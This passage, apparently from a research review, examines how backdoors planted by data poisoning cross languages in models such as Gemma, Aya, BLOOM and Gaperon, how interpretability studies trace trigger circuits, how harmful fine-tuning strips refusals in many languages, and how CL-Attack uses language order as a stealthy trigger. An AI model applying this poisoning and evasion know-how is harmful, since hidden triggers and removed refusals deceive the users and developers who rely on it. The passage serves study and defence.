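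The published version of the study, from November 2025, adds a test of 13 trigger words and reports much higher averages: 66.8% for Gemma, 54.3% for Llama and 41.4% for Aya. But each figure is the sum of three averages, which Beniwal and colleagues calculated separately for Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan source languages. Dividing by three gives means of 22.3%, 18.1% and 13.8%, which still include the source languages. Aya's mean is close to what a backdoor would produce if it worked only in the poisoned language.

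#### Gemma and Hindi

With 3.3% of all data poisoned, Gemma's backdoor transferred easily to Hindi from other languages but almost never from Hindi to them. Backdoors taught in the other five languages worked in Hindi 78.5% of the time on average. A backdoor taught in Hindi worked in 86.6% of Hindi tests but only 0.9% of the time in the other languages.

As with BLOOM, similarity between languages cannot explain why transfer differs by direction. Hindi is also not always a poor source. In Llama 3.1, a backdoor taught in Hindi produced the attacker's label in 36.4% of German tests and 25.0% of Portuguese tests, while backdoors taught in other languages produced it in at most 3.0% of Hindi tests. With "Google" as the trigger, Gemma's asymmetry disappeared because transfer into Hindi also failed, at 0.2% from English and at most 0.8% from any other language.

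Spelling may be part of the explanation. Beniwal and colleagues also tested a version of the two-letter string in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. With this version, Gemma's transfer to Hindi fell from 92.6% to 0.4% when the source language was English and to 0.2% when it was Spanish. They report that the two spellings gave ASRs within one percentage point of each other and conclude that transfer does not depend on script, but Gemma's Hindi results contradict that. The model had learned to react to particular characters and not to their Devanagari equivalent.

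It is also unclear which spelling of the trigger the Hindi-poisoned models learned. In the study's tables, changing the spelling affects only the results for Hindi test sentences, and even there the ASR of Hindi-poisoned models is identical for both spellings, in all three models and at every poisoning rate. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely. If the Hindi training data used the Devanagari spelling and the English test sentences used the Latin one, the backdoor would have failed in English because the triggers did not match, and the asymmetry would reveal little about Hindi itself.

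#### Llama's loss of accuracy

Llama 3.1 became worse at the task after poisoning, even in languages with clean data. The unpoisoned model averaged 77.6% accuracy across the six languages. With 3.3% of all data poisoned, accuracy in the languages with clean data averaged 66.1%. When Hindi was the poisoned language, for example, accuracy in English fell from 86.2% to 69.7%. A developer could notice a decline of this size in routine tests, so an attacker would want to avoid it.

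At a higher poisoning rate of 4.2% of all data, accuracy in the untouched languages recovered to 76.2%, and the attack success rate (ASR) in the source languages rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. This again suggests that some of the earlier runs trained badly.

Low accuracy also makes the transfer figures harder to interpret. After Hindi poisoning at the 3.3% rate, Llama correctly classified only 52.1% of German sentences without the trigger. With the trigger, 36.4% of German sentences received the attacker's label, but some of these may have been ordinary classification errors. The study reports how often the unpoisoned model gave that label, but not how often the poisoned model gave it without the trigger.

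### A null result from 2026

In their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tried to reproduce He and colleagues' transfer result in smaller, newer models. They used the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. All three were base models, which had not been instruction-tuned.

The training data consisted of 2,000 instructions and answers in each of English, Chinese and French. In one experiment, 200 of the English examples were tampered with, and in another, 200 of the Chinese ones. That is 10% of the source language's data and 3.3% of all data. The planted behaviour was a mention of McDonald's, added either by inserting a short phrase at a random place in the answer or by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer to include the phrase naturally.

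The ASR was 0% in all 24 combinations of two source languages, two ways of adding the phrase, three models and two untouched languages. Each combination had 300 test requests, so a true rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one success. The absence of the phrase is therefore well established, but the reason for it is less clear.

The backdoor often failed in the source language too. When Llama 3.2 3B learned from poisoned English data, it mentioned McDonald's in 0.7% of English tests with the inserted phrase and 1.0% with the rewritten answers, or two and three answers out of 300. A behaviour that the model has barely learned in English is unlikely to appear in French, so these combinations provide almost no evidence about transfer.

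Chinese poisoning worked better in Chinese, especially with the inserted phrase, so the zeros in English and French are more informative. Even so, the phrase appeared in training only in Chinese, within Chinese answers. To mention McDonald's in a French answer, the model would have had to translate the phrase or switch languages mid-sentence. The survey does not specify which wording counted as a success in French.

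A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues do not describe any trigger in the requests. If there was none, nothing distinguished the tenth of the English requests that called for a mention of McDonald's from the rest. The model would then have learned, at most, to add the name occasionally, and the experiment would not have tested a backdoor in the usual sense.

Other experiments in the survey support this reading. After a different attack that used no trigger and poisoned 10% of all training data, the same three models mentioned McDonald's in only 4.0% to 7.4% of answers. But when the trigger was the topic of Python programming, they inserted a planted line of code in 64.5% to 71.5% of the relevant answers, although only 1% of all training data was poisoned. Models of this size can evidently learn a backdoor when the poisoned data tie it to a trigger.

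Li and colleagues contrast their zeros with ASRs above 90% in BLOOM and GPT-4o, but the BLOOM rates came from poisoning two languages at once. With a single source language, the brand name averaged only 2.4% in BLOOM's unpoisoned languages, even with 1,000 poisoned examples and a clear trigger. One would therefore expect a result near zero from a smaller model with 200 poisoned examples.

The researchers suggest that their models' representations of different languages may not be aligned closely enough for transfer. That may be right, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that the models learned too little.

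### Are more capable models more exposed?

He and colleagues base this claim on three comparisons. Larger versions of BLOOM were more vulnerable than smaller ones, Gemma more than BLOOM, and GPT-4o more than GPT-3.5-turbo. The pattern is plausible for translated triggers because better models should be better at recognising them.

The same study contains an exception to this claim, which matters because there are only a handful of model families to compare. Llama 3 beats Gemma on several public benchmarks but had lower ASRs in most attacks, even after the researchers counted answers in the user's language.

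Aya is a stronger counterexample because its developers built it specifically for multilingual use, so it should have been among the most vulnerable if good multilingual models were generally more exposed. But across the two triggers and three poisoning rates in the table above, the attacker's label appeared in fewer than 5% of tests for 116 of the 120 pairings of a source language with an untouched one. The highest rate was 25.6%, from Spanish to Italian.

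Aya learned the backdoor well in the source language, so weak learning does not explain its low transfer. With 3.3% of all data poisoned, the backdoor worked in 94.2% of German tests when German was the source and 94.4% of Portuguese tests when Portuguese was. In the languages that were not poisoned, it worked in an average of 3.3% of tests with German as the source and 0.8% with Portuguese. Aya was also a good classifier before poisoning, with an average accuracy of 79.2% across the six languages. This was slightly higher than Llama 3.1's and far higher than Gemma's, although Gemma's baseline may be too low.

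These results are evidence against a general link between multilingual ability and exposure to these backdoors. A link could still exist for translated triggers, which nobody has tested on Aya. A model needs little knowledge of other languages to recognize a fixed string, so greater multilingual ability makes less difference with that kind of trigger.

Greater multilingual ability could even reduce transfer, because a good multilingual model can also tell languages apart. Gemma often learned to give the toxic label wherever the string appeared, while Aya mostly learned to give it only in the source language. Both rules fit the training data and a capable model can learn either, so capability alone does not determine which one it will learn.

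### Other explanations

The BLOOM experiments are good evidence that model size affects transfer within one family. Size does not explain the differences between Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Aya, which all have 7 to 8 billion parameters. BLOOM's smallest version, with 560 million parameters, still averaged about 30% for refusals in the user's language, although that figure includes the two source languages. The zeros from the 2026 survey therefore do not show that models below 4 billion parameters are safe.

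BLOOM showed much weaker transfer to languages missing from its pretraining data. Gemma averaged at least 94% in untouched languages, so a model trained mainly on English can still be exposed in many languages. Beniwal and colleagues name the distribution of pretraining languages as a main influence on transfer, but they did not vary it or compare measured amounts of text. All three of their models support all six languages, so whether a language is present does not explain the gap between the models.

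**The planted behaviour** clearly matters within a single model, since refusals in English spread much further in BLOOM than the brand name did. Results also differ for other tasks. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues poisoned a translation system's data for a language pair with little training text, and the attack succeeded in about 20% of cases on average for pairs with plenty of text. But a behaviour that is easy to produce does not always transfer. A toxicity label is easier to produce than a refusal in the user's language, yet Aya almost never gave the planted label in languages that had not been poisoned.

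In BLOOM, a fixed trigger worked far better than translated ones for most behaviours. Gemma's failure with the Devanagari spelling also shows how much transfer can depend on a matching string. But Gemma, Llama and Aya behaved very differently with the same fixed string, so the type of trigger cannot fully explain why transfer varies.

**Training method.** He and colleagues and Li and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA might produce narrower backdoors, but Gemma's transfer of 66.4% shows that it doesn't prevent them from crossing languages.

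The survey offers some indirect evidence that the training method matters. In an attack on agents that carry out computer commands, Li and colleagues could not plant the backdoor effectively with LoRA in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so they trained all parameters instead. A version of LoRA worked on the same models in another attack, which used a long quotation as the trigger. Neither experiment tested transfer between languages.

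Prior instruction tuning may also affect transfer. In the same attack on agents, with 16.6% of all training data poisoned, the backdoor worked in 20% of tests on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and 70% on the instruction-tuned version. The models in the toxicity experiments had already been instruction-tuned, whereas BLOOM had not.

No study of transfer has varied the training method, prior instruction tuning or the amount of multilingual pretraining on its own. Nor has anyone isolated the effect of including clean data in the untouched languages. The open models in all three studies had such data during training, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o did not. To separate these factors, researchers would need to train several models on the same poisoned data, test each with both fixed and translated triggers, count planted answers whatever their language, and repeat every run. Repeating runs is especially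 important because a small change in the poisoning rate moved Gemma's average for English as a source from 94.4% to 1.5%.

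## What inside the model carries a trigger across languages?

A translated trigger most likely works because the model has a representation of meaning that several languages share. If a model processes the Spanish and Chinese versions of a sentence in much the same way, a behaviour it learns to attach to one will also attach to the other. The evidence is mostly indirect. Researchers have looked at the internal states of models whose backdoors cross languages, but they haven't altered those states to see what happens. The experiments that did alter internal states used a different kind of backdoor, in which a Latin phrase switches the output to French or German.

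### The shared-representation hypothesis

A language model turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these numbers using information from earlier tokens. A token's numbers at a given layer are its hidden state. The hypothesis has four steps:

1. During pretraining, the model comes to give sentences with the same meaning similar hidden states, whatever language they are in.
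2. Poisoned Spanish examples train the model to show the planted behaviour when its hidden states look as they do after the Spanish trigger.
3. A Chinese translation of the trigger produces hidden states close to those.
4. The model responds as it learned to in Spanish, and the planted behaviour appears in Chinese.

The states in step 3 won't always be equally close. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, a model's representations of meaning overlap a good deal across languages but also have language-specific components, and the match depends on how similar the languages are, how many tokens they share and how the model was trained.

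A simplified linear model shows why this matters. Suppose the trigger in any language shifts the hidden state by $s + u$, where $s$ is a shared part and $u$ is a part specific to that language. Assume that these parts are at right angles to each other and that $u$ has the same length in every language. If the attacker poisons $k$ languages, a simple detector will start out pointing in the direction of the average shift in those languages. Its response to a translated trigger is then

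$$\frac{\text{response in an untouched language}}{\text{response in a source language}} = \frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |u|^2/k}$$

If the two parts are equally large, the ratio is 50% with one source language and 67% with two, because a second language strengthens the shared part of the detector and dilutes the specific parts. If the behaviour appears only above some threshold, this modest increase could turn almost no transfer into nearly complete transfer, as happened in French when He and colleagues poisoned both Portuguese and Vietnamese. Transfer can also differ by direction in this model, because a backdoor transfers less well from a language with a larger $u$. Nobody has fitted the model to real hidden states, so it only illustrates the reasoning.

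The hypothesis predicts that a translated trigger will work best in languages the model represents well, and that paraphrases will work too. The results for BLOOM and GPT-4o broadly fit these predictions. A fixed trigger should depend much less on shared meaning, which would explain why a fixed English sentence worked in German and Korean and the translated one did not.

Research on pretraining also suggests two separate routes for a trigger to cross languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tracks how a model learns to translate single words. The model first learns to copy tokens, which it does too often, and later learns to translate without relying on shared tokens. The paper attributes the second phase to shared representations. A fixed trigger may only require the model to recognise a familiar string, while a translated trigger requires something closer to translation.

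### Hidden states in poisoned models

He and colleagues recorded the hidden state of the last token in each triggered instruction. They plotted these states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They divided the test cases into three groups: cases in a poisoned language that showed the planted behaviour, cases in other languages that also showed it, and cases in other languages that didn't. In the other languages, the cases that showed the behaviour lay closer to the poisoned-language group than the cases that didn't. The researchers concluded that this closeness is why the attack crosses languages.

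The plot fits the hypothesis, but it would probably look similar if something else caused the transfer. The last token of the instruction comes shortly before the answer, so its hidden state may already reflect what the model is about to write. Inputs that lead to the same answer could end up close together for that reason alone.

The groups also differ in language. The backdoor usually failed in languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining, so most of the untransferred cases must have come from those languages. BLOOM might place them apart from the others even without a backdoor. Plotting the same inputs in an unpoisoned BLOOM would help rule this out.

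Beniwal and colleagues measured how well inputs separate into groups inside a model, using a silhouette score. For a single input, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to other members of its group and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the input sits firmly within its group, and a negative score means that it is closer to another one. They found that Germanic and Romance languages behaved alike and that Hindi differed. From this they concluded that the share of each language in the training data matters more for transfer than its script does. But the scores only describe how the groups are arranged. They can't identify what produced the arrangement or whether the backdoor relies on it.

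The researchers also drew two-dimensional maps that try to keep neighbouring points together. Triggered inputs spread across language boundaries after Gemma was poisoned in Spanish, while Hindi inputs became more isolated after Aya was poisoned in Hindi. This matches the attack success rates (ASRs), since Gemma's backdoor crossed from Spanish to other languages and Aya's stayed in Hindi. However, the two maps differ in both model and source language, so they don't show which of these explains the difference in ASR.

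Beniwal and colleagues used a third measure, the distances between languages in Aya, and reported no significant change after poisoning all six languages. These distances may be too coarse to show how a model handles a two-letter string, so similar distances before and after poisoning are weak evidence for or against transfer.

The transfer rates for Gemma also suggest that shared representations are not a sufficient explanation. When English was the source language, a small increase in the poisoning rate almost eliminated transfer. The models trained at the two poisoning rates started from the same pretrained Gemma, with the same shared representations. Unless fine-tuning changed those representations substantially, they can make transfer possible but can't determine whether it happens. The model still has to learn a trigger detector that uses them.

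### Information-flow traces

Beniwal and colleagues also used the LM Transparency Tool to try to trace the trigger's influence through Gemma. The tool works backwards from the predicted token, keeping the connections between tokens and layers that contribute most to the prediction. It then produces a diagram of the main routes that information took.

When researchers tested a model poisoned in Spanish on a German sentence, the main routes through the model bypassed the trigger. They saw the same result with a Hindi sentence, and with an English sentence given to a model poisoned in English. They describe the mechanism as concealed and conclude that it is hard to trace with current tools.

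The trigger must still have had an effect, because the model gave the attacker's label when it was present and rarely otherwise. Its influence may have been spread over many weak connections that the tool left out. Or nearby tokens may have picked up the information in early layers and passed it on, so that the later routes appeared to start from them. The traces don't show which explanation is right. The English example looked the same, so they also show nothing specific to crossing languages.

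Researchers can test whether a component matters by replacing its output and measuring how the model's answer changes, rather than only observing where information seems to travel. They have done this with backdoors in Gaperon.

### Gaperon and its harmless triggers

*Gaperon* (2025) describes models trained mainly on English and French. To give researchers harmless triggers to study, the developers inserted one of two three-word Latin phrases into English training texts and continued each text in another language. One phrase switches the models' output to French and the other to German. The developers used 25,600 samples for each phrase.

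The triggers switched the language more than 89% of the time in the smallest model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and more than 98% of the time in the 8-billion and 24-billion versions. The planted behaviour is easy to measure because researchers can compare the probabilities of French and English words instead of judging whether an answer is hateful or unhelpful.

Two studies from 2026 use these triggers to find the components involved. The same five researchers wrote both, so the studies are not independent checks on each other. Three of the five also helped develop Gaperon.

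### Attention heads that set the output language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the triggers use components that Gaperon already had for choosing a language. They focused on attention heads, which move information between tokens.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on an English text with the real trigger, and again with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. Then they copied the average output of one attention head from the first kind of run into the second. If this made the French continuation more likely, that head carried some of the information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one. They measured the effect as

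$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

where $y$ is the first token of the continuation in the target language.

They used the same method to find the heads that normally set the output language. Neither run had a trigger, and the two differed in whether the preceding text was in English or the target language. The test texts came from 1,000 English web passages, which they translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

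They then compared the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. The index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, which means the two lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

Other results also support the idea that the triggers act through ordinary language components. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon, so the heads are not just a product of the poisoning. In each model, Lasnier and colleagues examined the head that best matched in both experiments. In the two larger models, its average output after the French trigger resembled its output after French text, with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0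 means no relation) of at least 0.37. The German results were similar. Outputs for French and German were much less alike, so the head seems to carry information about which language to use. In the smallest model, the match for French was only 0.13.

The researchers also removed the shared heads to test whether the model depends on them. For German, removal made the model much worse at predicting the continuation, both with the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8-billion and 24-billion models. The researchers suggest that Gaperon has other ways to produce French because it was trained on so much of it. That is plausible, but the shared heads are still not essential to the French trigger in the larger models.

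Some overlap is also unsurprising because the planted behaviour is a change of language, so a trigger would at some point have to affect the components that choose the language. A backdoor that makes the model refuse or insert a brand name might use quite different heads, a question Lasnier and colleagues leave open.

### A three-phase circuit

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. The model splits the three Latin words into nine tokens and has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. The researchers usually replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, restored one component at a time to its original state, and measured how far the output moved back towards French:

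$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $LD$ is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. "Clean" refers to the input with the real trigger, "corrupt" to the input with noise in place of the trigger, and "patched" to the corrupt input with one component restored. Most experiments used 100 prompts.

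The model recognises the trigger through attention heads in layers 3 to 7, which gather information from the trigger's tokens and write it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. The effect is spread over many heads. In layers 3 to 6, no single head accounted for more than about 3% of it, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. The complete phrase worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time. The fifth, which reversed the words, worked 69.8% of the time. With the tokens shuffled across the words, only 12% of prompts led to French. The model therefore seems to recognise each word and then combine the three largely regardless of their order.

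In the **middle layers**, from layer 8 to layer 30, the information stays at the last position but no longer resembles ordinary French. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English text by its hidden states. For much of this stretch, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though the model was about to switch to French. Replacing the hidden state at the last position still stopped the switch.

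**Producing French.** The feed-forward block in the last layer, which processes each position separately, turns this information into higher scores for French words. Restoring this block alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributed another 22% on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and the role of this attention is unclear.

The trigger's effect depends on the hidden state at the last position. Replacing that state at any layer removed the effect almost completely. This is partly expected, because the model always predicts the next token from the last position. But the trigger's other tokens were still intact, and later layers could have read them again. They evidently didn't do so enough to restore the effect.

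Kulumba and colleagues also checked whether noise had distorted their results. The noise made the model produce garbled text in six of ten examples, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery changed by only about three percentage points in the middle and late layers, but it rose from 1% to 47% at layer 3. The broader pattern was the same, although the exact figures for the earliest layers are unreliable.

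#### Is the signal really separate from French?

The study's central claim is that the trigger's signal travels along a direction at right angles to the one that separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of the circuit. The researchers calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of translated sentences, and the pairs agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, they found no stable French direction to compare it with.

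The probes are limited too, because they were trained on sentences entirely in French or entirely in English, where the text so far and its likely continuation are in the same language. In a triggered prompt, the two languages differ, since the text is mostly English and the continuation will be French. A probe that classifies the prompt as English may only be recognising the language of the input. The safer conclusion is that these probes miss the signal, which is still a problem for anyone trying to detect such a backdoor by looking for French in the middle layers.

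### Do the two studies agree?

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1B, 8B and 24B | 8B |
| Triggers | French and German | French |
| Replacement for the trigger | Similar Latin phrases | Noise or common English words |
| Components tested | Individual attention heads in all layers | Heads in layers 3 to 6, and the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer |
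| Main conclusion | The trigger uses existing language heads | The signal looks unlike French until the last layer |

Both studies found that the model detects the trigger in its early layers. Lasnier and colleagues placed detection between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, depending on the model and language. Both studies found that the trigger eventually affects components that the model uses for ordinary language.

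They differ over what happens in between. "Hijack" suggests that the trigger takes over existing machinery, while "detour" suggests that it mostly avoids it. The measurements conflict less than these words suggest. Kulumba and colleagues' finding that no head exceeds about 3% applies only to the early layers. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified in the 8-billion-parameter model are mostly in the last third, where the other study didn't measure heads separately. One head that responded to both triggers is in layer 17, where Kulumba and colleagues found the unexplained contribution from attention. So the trigger could be carried in an unfamiliar form through some layers and still act through language heads in later ones.

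The German results are harder to reconcile. Lasnier and colleagues got clear results for the German trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Kulumba and colleagues found their own German measurements too noisy to interpret and suggested that the model was too weak in German, which they estimated made up less than 1% of its training data. But the German trigger works more than 98% of the time in this model, so their method may have been less suited to German, whatever the model's ability in the language.

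Neither study tested cross-lingual transfer. The triggers change the language of the output, but each trigger is a fixed Latin phrase and the text before it was in English. The researchers didn't translate the phrase or place it in text in another language, such as Spanish. The results explain how a model can recognise a string and carry out a planted behaviour, but not how it could connect a Spanish trigger with a Chinese one, which is the central step in the shared-representation hypothesis.

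The same methods could test that step. A researcher could take a model in which a Spanish backdoor fails in German, copy hidden states from the Spanish trigger into the German prompt one layer at a time, and see which layers make the planted behaviour appear. In a model where the backdoor also works in Chinese, removing the components that respond to both the Spanish and Chinese triggers should stop it in both languages. No published study seems to have tried either experiment.

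### Harmful fine-tuning without a trigger

A change in behaviour can also cross languages without a trigger. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, in one language at a time. Both models had previously learned to refuse such requests, but after this training they answered many of them in all nine languages tested.

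To find the parameters responsible, the researchers then scored each one's importance by multiplying how much it had changed in fine-tuning by how strongly it affected the model's prediction of harmful answers. They kept the top 20% for each test language and found that the sets overlapped. After English fine-tuning of Qwen2, the English set shared 90.5% of its parameters with the Italian set and 61.5% with the Arabic set. It shared 36.2% with a set chosen in the same way from harmless English instructions.

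Overlap alone would only show another correlation, so they copied the changed values of shared parameters into the original model and left the rest unchanged. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Qwen2 answered harmfully.

| Version of Qwen2 | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| After harmful English fine-tuning | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
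| Original with shared parameters copied in | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Original with a second set copied in | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

Copying these parameters reproduced much of the effect in every language. Copying them into a Llama 3.1 model that other developers had adapted to Turkish raised the rate of harmful answers in Turkish from 2.9% to 19.4%, although the researchers had not used Turkish to choose the parameters.

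This is stronger evidence than a plot of hidden states because the researchers changed the model and observed the result. But the parameters they found are not the only ones that can produce the behaviour. When they froze those parameters and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, the model learned the behaviour through a second set, which had no overlap with the first and was about as effective (last row of the table).

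The amount of overlap also predicts behaviour poorly. After harmful fine-tuning in Chinese, Qwen2 gave harmful answers more often in English than in Chinese, even though the relevant English and Chinese parameters overlapped by only 69.7%. Across all the test languages at once, Poppi and colleagues found an overlap of 40.7% after Chinese fine-tuning, only slightly above the 36.9% for harmless instructions.

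These results are evidence that training in one language can change a behaviour in many, which is one part of the explanation for backdoors. They are weaker evidence about triggers, because a model that has lost its tendency to refuse can behave the same way on every harmful request, while a backdoored model must distinguish triggered inputs from normal ones. The loss of a general tendency could easily carry over to other languages even if recognition of a particular sentence did not.

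Later work also suggests that changes to safety are less uniform than Poppi and colleagues' results imply. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. They then tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests in English and in the training language.

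The effects varied in size and direction. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, but training it in languages other than English generally made it comply less often with harmful requests in English. Training Llama 3.2 3B in any of the nine languages increased its compliance in English, but only four of the languages increased compliance when the model was tested in the language it was trained in. Changes in general ability did not consistently explain the differences.

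The two studies used different data and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Harmful examples make a model more compliant, while harmless ones have no consistent effect in either direction. But a model evidently doesn't have a single safety setting that changes by the same amount in every language. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) adds that safety signals are spread over several layers, so a method that examines only one layer could miss some of them.

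### Meaning and output language

Other studies agree with Harrasse and colleagues that models partly separate meaning from output language. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several of them, and *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding a simple vector to a model's hidden states changed its output language. This would be difficult if language and meaning were completely entangled.

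A partial separation could help explain why BLOOM sometimes answered a triggered French request with an apology in Spanish. The decision to refuse had crossed languages, but the model hadn't combined it with the normal signal for French output.

The components that languages share for one kind of task may be a poor guide to another kind. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, grammatical mechanisms carried over better between languages with similar structures, and the amount of training data made little difference. Backdoors in BLOOM showed almost the opposite pattern, as they often failed to pass between Spanish and Portuguese when only one was poisoned, and usually worked poorly in languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining. Recognising a translated sentence probably depends more on how well the model has learned the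 words than on how similar the grammars are.

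## Can a mixture of languages be the trigger?

A mixture of languages can be the trigger. In CL-Attack, which Zheng and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025, the trigger is the order in which languages appear in a text. The attack succeeded in every test on two classification tasks and in 91% to 100% of tests on question answering. However, a model that reacted to any mixture of languages would get the same scores, so they don't show that the models learned the order. The difference matters because people who mix languages would set off the backdoor by accident more often if any mixture triggered it than if only a particular order did.

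### The attack and its results

The table shows how the trigger works, using a harmless hotel review in three segments. Only the languages change from row to row.

| "The room was quiet." | "Breakfast was good." | "The station is close." | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | English | German | Planted answer |
| German | English | Chinese | Normal answer |
| English | English | English | Normal answer |

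Another triggered text could be about football or tax law and share no words with this one. The two texts would have only their sequence of languages in common.

Zheng and colleagues designed the attack to avoid the weaknesses of earlier triggers. Fixed words are easy to find and filter out. Triggers based on grammar or style are harder to spot, but they don't suit every text and can change its meaning.

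The experiments tested the attack on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2 1.5B. The tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative, predicting a review's rating, and answering questions. The main trigger was a mixture of Chinese, English and German, and the default poisoning rate was 5% of all training examples. The experiments also compared this attack with ones that used a word, a sentence or a style as the trigger.

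CL-Attack's success rate is near 100%, but the ordinary sentence that He and colleagues used as a trigger with BLOOM worked about as well in the language they had poisoned. The case for a mixed-language trigger therefore depends on whether it is harder to notice and easier to apply. Zheng and colleagues report that it withstands existing defences better than the other triggers, and that their own countermeasure, TranslateDefense, only partly stops it.

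It makes sense that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could learn this trigger. A multilingual model must already track the language of a text to continue it properly, so the poisoned examples only have to connect that information with a new answer. Recognising a translated trigger demands more of the model, which may be why model size mattered so much for transfer in BLOOM.

None of these results is evidence of cross-lingual transfer. The poisoned examples and the triggered test inputs used the same three languages, Chinese, English and German, in the same order. A test of transfer would have to change the languages, for example by training on that sequence and testing on Japanese, French, Dutch. If the trigger still worked, the model would have learned a more abstract pattern, such as "three languages in a row".

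### Order or mere presence?

If all the clean training examples are in a single language, several rules would fit the training data perfectly and differ only on inputs the model hasn't seen. In the table, "yes" means that a model following the rule would give the planted answer.

| Rule the model might learn | Chinese, English, German | German, English, Chinese | French, English, German | English, Chinese | One language |
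|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly this order | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| These three languages in any order | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| German after another language | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any mixture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The attack success rate (ASR) covers only the first column of answers, and clean accuracy on ordinary text covers only the last. All four rules agree in each of these columns, so a model that reacted to every mixture could score 100% on the attack and lose nothing on a standard benchmark. The three columns in between are needed to tell the rules apart.

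Zheng and colleagues intend their backdoor not to respond to other combinations. The most direct way to teach a model this is to include other mixtures in the training data with their proper answers, which would rule out the broader rules. How narrow the backdoor becomes then depends on which mixtures the training data cover. With three segments and three languages there are 27 possible sequences, of which three use a single language, 18 use two and six use all three. Excluding the trigger, there are 23 mixed sequences, few enough to test them all. Those tests would still not show how the model responds to mixtures that include other languages, such as French or Japanese.

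There are two reasons to doubt that a model will learn the exact order unless its training data require it. One comes from Gaperon, the model with the Latin trigger phrases. Its training data contained the three words in only one order, but Kulumba and colleagues found that the order mostly didn't affect its response.

The other reason is that models already use crude cues to deal with mixed text. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, gave five models prompts that combined Korean and English without specifying a language for the answer. When an English prompt contained some Korean, the models were significantly more likely to answer in the language of its last word. The first word had no comparable effect, but the proportion of Korean to Latin characters also mattered. A model this sensitive to the end of a prompt could easily learn the third rule in the table, under which only the final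 switch to German counts. The study examined the choice of output language in models without a planted backdoor, so it gives a reason to test whether CL-Attack produces such a shortcut but doesn't prove that it does.

### How often do people mix languages?

Many people will accidentally set off a backdoor that responds to any mixture of languages, but almost nobody will if it responds only to Chinese, English and German in that order.

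*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) measured language mixing among 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where one would expect a lot of it because many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, one about university life and one about local food and culture. They could write in any language and switch at any time.

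Only 13 of their 479 messages, or 2.7%, contained more than one language. Most of these combined English with Dutch or Papiamentu. On a service with a million messages a day from similar users, a backdoor triggered by any mixture of languages would activate about 27,000 times a day, and someone would probably notice. The exact three-language trigger might never occur in those messages.

The rate could well be higher elsewhere. The chatbot always opened in English, which may have led students to stay in English. Their messages were also short, averaging between 6 and 11 words depending on the group and topic, which left little room for a second language, let alone a third.

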